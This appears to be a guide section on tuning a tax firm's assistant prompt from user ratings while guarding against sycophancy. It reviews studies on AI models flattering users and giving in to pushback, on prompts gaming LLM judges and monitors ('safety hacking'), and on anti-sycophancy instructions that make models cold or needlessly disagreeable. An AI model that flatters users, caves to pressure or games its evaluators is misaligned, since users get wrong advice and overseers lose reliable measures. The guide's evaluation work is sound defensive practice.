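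In *Stayin' Aligned Over Time* (2026), people rated their own real conversations with language models twice. Trust was the only rating that changed significantly, and most changes were downward. This is weak evidence, because the study tested several ratings and the p-value for trust was only just under 0.05 (p = 0.045). People changed their ratings after trying the advice, checking it, or coming across something that made them reconsider. Later ratings also come too late to use in a two-week test, but a firm can use them to check whether the prompts that won earlier tests were the right choice.

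### Checking rated answers against the truth

A more direct safeguard is to have experts check a random sample of answers. Suppose the tax firm's accountants check 500 rated answers from each of the two prompts in the first example, without knowing an answer's rating or which prompt produced it.

| | Old prompt: approved | Old prompt: disapproved | Supportive prompt: approved | Supportive prompt: disapproved |
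|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 324 | 126 | 300 | 110 |
| Wrong | 26 | 24 | 70 | 20 |

As before, approval rises from 70% to 74% and accuracy falls from 90% to 82%. The four cells also show that approval of right answers barely changed, from 72% under the old prompt to 73% under the supportive one, while approval of wrong answers rose from 52% to 78%. Because users now approved wrong answers slightly more often than right ones, a thumbs-up had become weak evidence that an answer was wrong.

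The correction formula given earlier, accuracy = (approval − f) / (1 − f − g), uses the share of wrong answers that users approve (f) and the share of right answers that they reject (g). For the old prompt, these are 0.52 and 0.28. If the firm reused these figures to correct the supportive prompt's 74% approval, it would get 0.22 / 0.20, or 110% accuracy.

*Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* found the same failure in real data when correcting LLM judges' scores. On a set of biology questions, one model was 4.8 percentage points more accurate than another. When the correction used the same judge error rates for both models, it put the first model 33 points behind, with a 95% interval that excluded zero.

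*Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* describes a safer method, called prediction-powered inference, which uses a checked sample from the same system. In its adjustable form,

accuracy = accuracy in the sample + λ × (approval in all ratings − approval in the sample)

The best λ is larger when approval tracks accuracy more closely. With many unchecked ratings, the best λ is about 0.09 for the old prompt and −0.04 for the supportive one, so the thumbs add almost nothing to what the accountants found. An LLM judge that tracks accuracy well would have a larger λ and could save a lot of checking. For a firm that prefers the older formula, *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (2025) provides a confidence interval and a way to divide the checked sample to narrow it.

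With 500 checked answers per prompt, the eight-point fall in accuracy has a typical error of 2.2 points, so it is clearly real. The error rises to 4.9 points with only 100 per prompt, and the fall could then be chance. A small firm can therefore detect only large declines this way. The sample should also include unrated answers, because users who rate answers are not typical of all users.

### Limits in place of weights

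Once the firm measures accuracy, it can choose the prompt with the highest sum of approval and accuracy. Alternatively, it can treat accuracy as a constraint, discarding every prompt below a minimum accuracy and picking the one with the highest approval from the rest.

| Prompt | Approval | Accuracy | Sum | At least 90% accurate? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old | 70 | 90 | 160 | yes |
| Explains its corrections | 72 | 91 | 163 | yes |
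| Supportive | 74 | 82 | 156 | no |
| Openly flattering | 88 | 78 | 166 | no |

The sum selects the flattering prompt, because its 18-point gain in approval outweighs its 12-point loss in accuracy. The constraint selects the prompt that explains its corrections. Counting accuracy twice would also select that prompt here, but a flattering prompt with 99% approval would still score higher. With any fixed weight, including the penalty per endorsed mistake discussed earlier, a large enough gain in approval can outweigh a loss in accuracy.

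A minimum accuracy requirement still allows accuracy to be traded for approval above that minimum. If the firm required only 85%, a prompt could lose five points of accuracy in exchange for higher approval. The minimum should therefore stay close to the original prompt's accuracy and should not be lowered each time a new prompt wins.

Dong, Pryzant and colleagues (2026) tested the idea with *CAPO* (constraint-aware prompt optimisation). An unrelated method from 2025 has the same name. The developer sets limits on quantities such as the number of tool calls or the length of the prompt. The optimiser ranks prompts by their task score minus a weighted penalty for exceeding the limits. After each round, it raises the weight of any limit that the best prompts exceed and lowers the weight of any limit they stay well below.

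They tested the method on three groups of tasks with two models, and one of its two versions met every limit in all six combinations of task group and model. The optimisers with fixed weights and the one that used Pareto selection each met every limit in at most one combination. Pareto selection can keep a prompt that breaks every limit if no other prompt beats it on every measure. The limits covered areas such as tool use and safety, not sycophancy, and meeting them meant only that the averages on the test set were within bounds.

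A prompt that just meets a limit in a test may exceed it in use. *Risk-certified prompt optimization for LLM-as-a-judge guardrails* (2026) aims to choose a prompt that meets the limit with a set probability. If the tax firm wants 95% confidence that at most 10% of answers are wrong, a prompt can make no more than 38 errors in 500 answers. If the firm tests several prompts, the number allowed is smaller, because one could pass by luck. The old prompt, with 50 errors, would fail too, so the firm would have to accept a looser limit or improve its assistant first.

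Checking the accuracy of every candidate prompt takes many tests. *Efficient Multi-objective Prompt Optimization via Pure-exploration Bandits* (2026) reduces the number by focusing on prompts that could still be the best one within a set limit. In experiments with 100 prompts and a limit on brevity, this recovered more than 80 or 90% of the best permitted prompt's score, depending on the setting, once enough tests were allowed. Testing all prompts equally recovered 20 to 50%.

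A constraint works only as well as the measurement it relies on. *Safety Hacking in Constrained Best-of-N Inference-time Scaling* (2026) defines safety hacking as choosing an output that passes a learned safety check but is unsafe. Similarly, if an LLM judge measures the tax assistant's accuracy, the search can find prompts that produce wrong answers the judge accepts. Wahi reports that a prompt change in a live system raised the share of explanations a judge accepted from 23.1% to 80.0%. The new prompt used the judge's preferred vocabulary, but the system was no more precise at finding defects.

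### How far to let the search run

Fewer rounds of optimisation give a prompt fewer chances to win by luck or to drift, but no experiment supports a particular number. Wahi points out that true quality can rise throughout a search, rise and then fall, or fall from the start. To tell when to stop, a developer needs a measurement that the optimiser does not use.

Limiting how far a new prompt departs from the original is difficult because a cap on the number of edited words doesn't limit changes in the model's behaviour. When training a model's weights, a developer can penalise changes in its output directly. For prompts, a better measure than counting edited words is to run the original and the new prompt on the same 200 questions and count how often the conclusion changes. Someone can then read those cases. This precaution is reasonable, but it is supported by argument rather than experimental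 evidence.

### Testing for sycophancy before release

In the basic test, the tester asks the model the same question twice and changes only the user's stated view. For example, a van owner says in one version that she believes she can deduct the full cost, and in the other that she can deduct only the share that matches her work use. The correct answer is the same in both, so if the model's conclusion changes, her opinion has influenced it. Each version needs several runs, because a model that gives in 20% of the time would appear never to do so if the tester looked only at its most likely answer.

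*Dual-Stance Evaluation of Sycophancy* (Buchan, 2026) shows why testing only one side of a claim is not enough. A Llama model agreed 90% of the time that books are better than films and usually rejected the opposite claim, so it had a stable preference. Testing only the first claim would have made this look like flattery. On cats and dogs, the model agreed with whichever view the user stated.

The user should also be right in some test questions. *Sycophancy Is Not One Thing* (2025) distinguishes agreeing with a true claim, agreeing with a false one, correcting a false one and wrongly disputing a true one. A test with only false claims would miss cases where the model wrongly disputes a true one. For personal disputes, which have no answer key, *Affective Context Amplifies Sycophancy in LLM Responses* (2026) first asks the model for a neutral judgement of a post, then sends the same text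 as a user's message and compares the two verdicts.

Ready-made tests differ in what they count as a failure.

| Test | What the user does | What counts as sycophantic |
|---|---|---|
| SycEval (2025) | objects once to a factual answer | the answer changes from right to wrong or from wrong to right |
| SYCON Bench (2025) | keeps pushing back for five rounds | the model changes sides |
| ELEPHANT (2026) | asks for personal advice | the reply validates feelings, hedges or accepts the user's framing |
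| FIGS (2026) | adapts the pressure over five messages | agreement, praise or advice that the evidence does not support |

According to *PARROT* (2025), SycEval reported an overall sycophancy rate near 58%, and most of the changed answers went from wrong to right. Pulipaka and colleagues, who built FIGS, reran 400 of its items with a newer model. The test flagged 93 items when GPT-4o graded the answers and 40 when Gemini 3.8 Flash graded the same answers. The FIGS team judged that half of those 40 were flagged by mistake. In nine, the model had made a valid correction, and in eleven it had kept its answer but worded it differently from the reference.

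The other two tests had similar problems. SYCON's method counted a change of side in 25 of 55 conversations where the user had supplied good new evidence, and the FIGS judge found nothing wrong with 14 of the 25. One of ELEPHANT's three scorers flagged all 50 replies that were warm but reached the right conclusion. Pulipaka and colleagues also wrote 200 cold replies designed to do well on ELEPHANT. The same scorer flagged only 2.5% of them, but their own judge failed 56.5% for ignoring what the person had shared. They used their own judge as the standard throughout, and they acknowledge that its scores are not ground truth.

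Small changes in the wording of an objection can also affect how often models give in. SycEval found that models give in more often when an objection comes before their answer than after it. Gupta, Jindal and colleagues (2026), in *Are You Sure You're Sure?*, noticed that among SycEval's weaker objections, only those placed before the answer named an alternative. In small models, naming one raised the rate of following the user by 14 to 50 percentage points. When early and late objections both named an alternative, the effect of timing reversed in three of five comparisons.

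*Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) also found that naming a wrong answer raised every model's rate but mostly left the models' ranking unchanged. A developer should therefore trust the difference between two prompts on the same test more than either prompt's rate alone.

Tests should allow full replies and run for several turns. *Room to Reconsider* (2026) found that when a model has no room to finish reasoning, the rates at which it gives in and corrects its own mistakes rise and fall together. With full replies they no longer do, so a test should report both. In FIGS, 94% of the failures came after the first reply. In *Measuring Opinion Bias and Sycophancy via LLM-based Persuasion* (2026), the rate under direct questioning rose from 22% to 71% over the conversation.

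A low score on one test does little to predict scores on the others. *PARROT* reports correlations below 0.3 between the parts of Syco-bench, which cover taking sides, mirroring the user, favouring the user's own work and accepting delusions. The tax firm needs a test with questions about tax more than it needs a general score. OpenAI promised tests of this kind after the GPT-4o episode, and Zhu and colleagues used one to exclude a prompt for Ash.

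### When the judge shares the bias

A judge that favours agreement with the user will miss the sycophancy it is supposed to detect. *One Bias After Another* (2026) tested five reward models, which often serve as automatic judges. It added a user's wrong suggestion to questions that a model had got right, and the model switched to the wrong answer in 12 to 87% of cases, depending on the model and the questions.

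Prompted LLM judges can do better. *The Granularity Gap* (2026) used a Gemini model to grade Gemini models and found it slightly stricter than DeepSeek V3, an outside judge. In the persuasion study, four judges from different companies all agreed on 70% of conversations, and at least three agreed on 91%. But the judges could still share a bias.

Only human labels can reveal a shared bias, and *Sycophancy Claims about Language Models* (2025) found that studies of sycophancy rarely collect them. Pulipaka and colleagues did collect them, and their judge's agreement with the human labels on new conversations was 0.63, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement. People had agreed with each other at about 0.60 on an earlier set, so the judge was about as reliable as a person, although people often disagree on this question.

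Paired questions reduce the problem because the judge only needs to identify what each answer concludes, which it can do without seeing the user's opinion. For questions with an answer key, a program can sometimes compare the conclusions.

### Reading the changed lines and keeping a control group

Reading a prompt before release takes little effort. Wahi notes that copied examples, instructions to use outside tools and changes to the output format are easy to spot this way. In Biddulph and Carroll's experiments, most exploits were also obvious in the text and deleting them helped, though their LLM monitor had been told what to look for. Comparing the new prompt with the old one line by line helps reviewers catch deletions as well as additions.

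A long-term control group keeps a small share of users on the original prompt. It can reveal slow effects, as Facebook's two-year test of its quality controls did. Company policy did not allow such a group for Ash.

For a small firm, the bigger obstacle is having too few users. Five per cent of 1,000 users is 50 people, too few to detect anything but a very large drop. Such a firm can still keep the original prompt and run it on the same test questions as each new winning prompt. This comparison measures changes in accuracy and sycophancy, but not in how users behave.

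### Instructions against sycophancy

The developer can also write the safeguard into the prompt. *Is Sycophancy a Form of In-Context Updating?* (2026) uses two versions for comparison. The mild version is an instruction to check a user's claim before agreeing and to point out problems gently. The firmer one is an instruction to put "useful disagreement over user approval" and not to change an answer just because the user pushes back.

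Results depend on the model and the test. *Beacon* (2025) asked models to choose between a sycophantic and a principled reply, and found that instructions generally failed to reduce sycophancy and often made the choices less accurate. In one example, the model still chose the reply that strongly validated the user's suspicion of her partner. But the accuracy-first prompt in FIGS sharply reduced sycophancy in all eight of the newer models tested. The newer models may not be the only reason for the difference, because FIGS also scored whole conversations rather than a choice between two texts.

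In FIGS, the safeguard also made models colder. Failures to acknowledge or respect what users had shared rose in all eight models, significantly in five, and about half of these failures were severe. Changing the wording did not solve this. A three-sentence accuracy prompt made three of four models colder, and a version that explicitly allowed warmth still made two colder. The hand-written prompt kept models warm, but it was tuned on the same scoring rules later used to grade it, so it may do less well elsewhere.

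Another kind of overcorrection is needless disagreement. FIGS included conversations in which the user supplied good evidence, and no model refused to update in any of the 16 runs. But Buchan found needless disagreement with a different technique, which alters a model's internal activity to make it agree less. It cut agreement by 89% on topics where the model had been sycophantic, but also by 20% on plain facts, such as that the Earth is round. *Room to Reconsider* suggests a similar problem in short replies, where suppressing unwarranted changes of answer also suppresses warranted ones.

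Suppose users are right on 70 of 100 questions, and the assistant endorses 30% of their false claims and disputes 2% of their true ones. It makes 10.4 errors. A new instruction changes both rates to 10%, which leaves 10 errors, but a test containing only mistaken users would show errors falling by two thirds. If users were right on 90 of 100 questions, the new instruction would more than double errors, from 4.8 to 10.

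A developer can stop an optimiser from deleting such an instruction by placing it in a part of the prompt that the optimiser cannot edit.

### A procedure for a small team

The steps below follow the order of the tuning loop. Few of the experiments behind them tuned prompts on real users' ratings, so most of the evidence comes from closely related settings.

| Step | Basis |
|---|---|
| 1. Save the original prompt and write about 200 paired test questions, with users who are right as well as users who are wrong. | Evidence for testing both sides; the number is a judgement |
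| 2. Before the search, set a minimum accuracy and a maximum rate of endorsed mistakes, based on the original prompt. | Evidence that limits work better than fixed weights, though not for sycophancy |
| 3. Write a short instruction on correcting users kindly, test it for coldness and needless disagreement, and lock it. | Evidence for the instruction; argument for the lock |
| 4. Ask users about things they can judge, and ask some of them again after the outcome. | Evidence from trained weights and one small study of real use |
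| 5. Discard every candidate that breaks a limit. Check any LLM judge against human labels first. | Evidence from Ash for the gate, and from several studies for checking the judge |
| 6. Read every added and deleted line. | Evidence from LLM monitors; argument for human readers |
| 7. Run the live test for a number of ratings fixed in advance, and keep the old prompt unless the gain is clear. | Established statistics |
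| 8. Have an expert check at least 100 random answers from the winner and from the old prompt. | Established statistics; detects only large declines |
| 9. Every few rounds, run the original prompt and the current one on the same questions, and go back if the current one is worse. | Argument |
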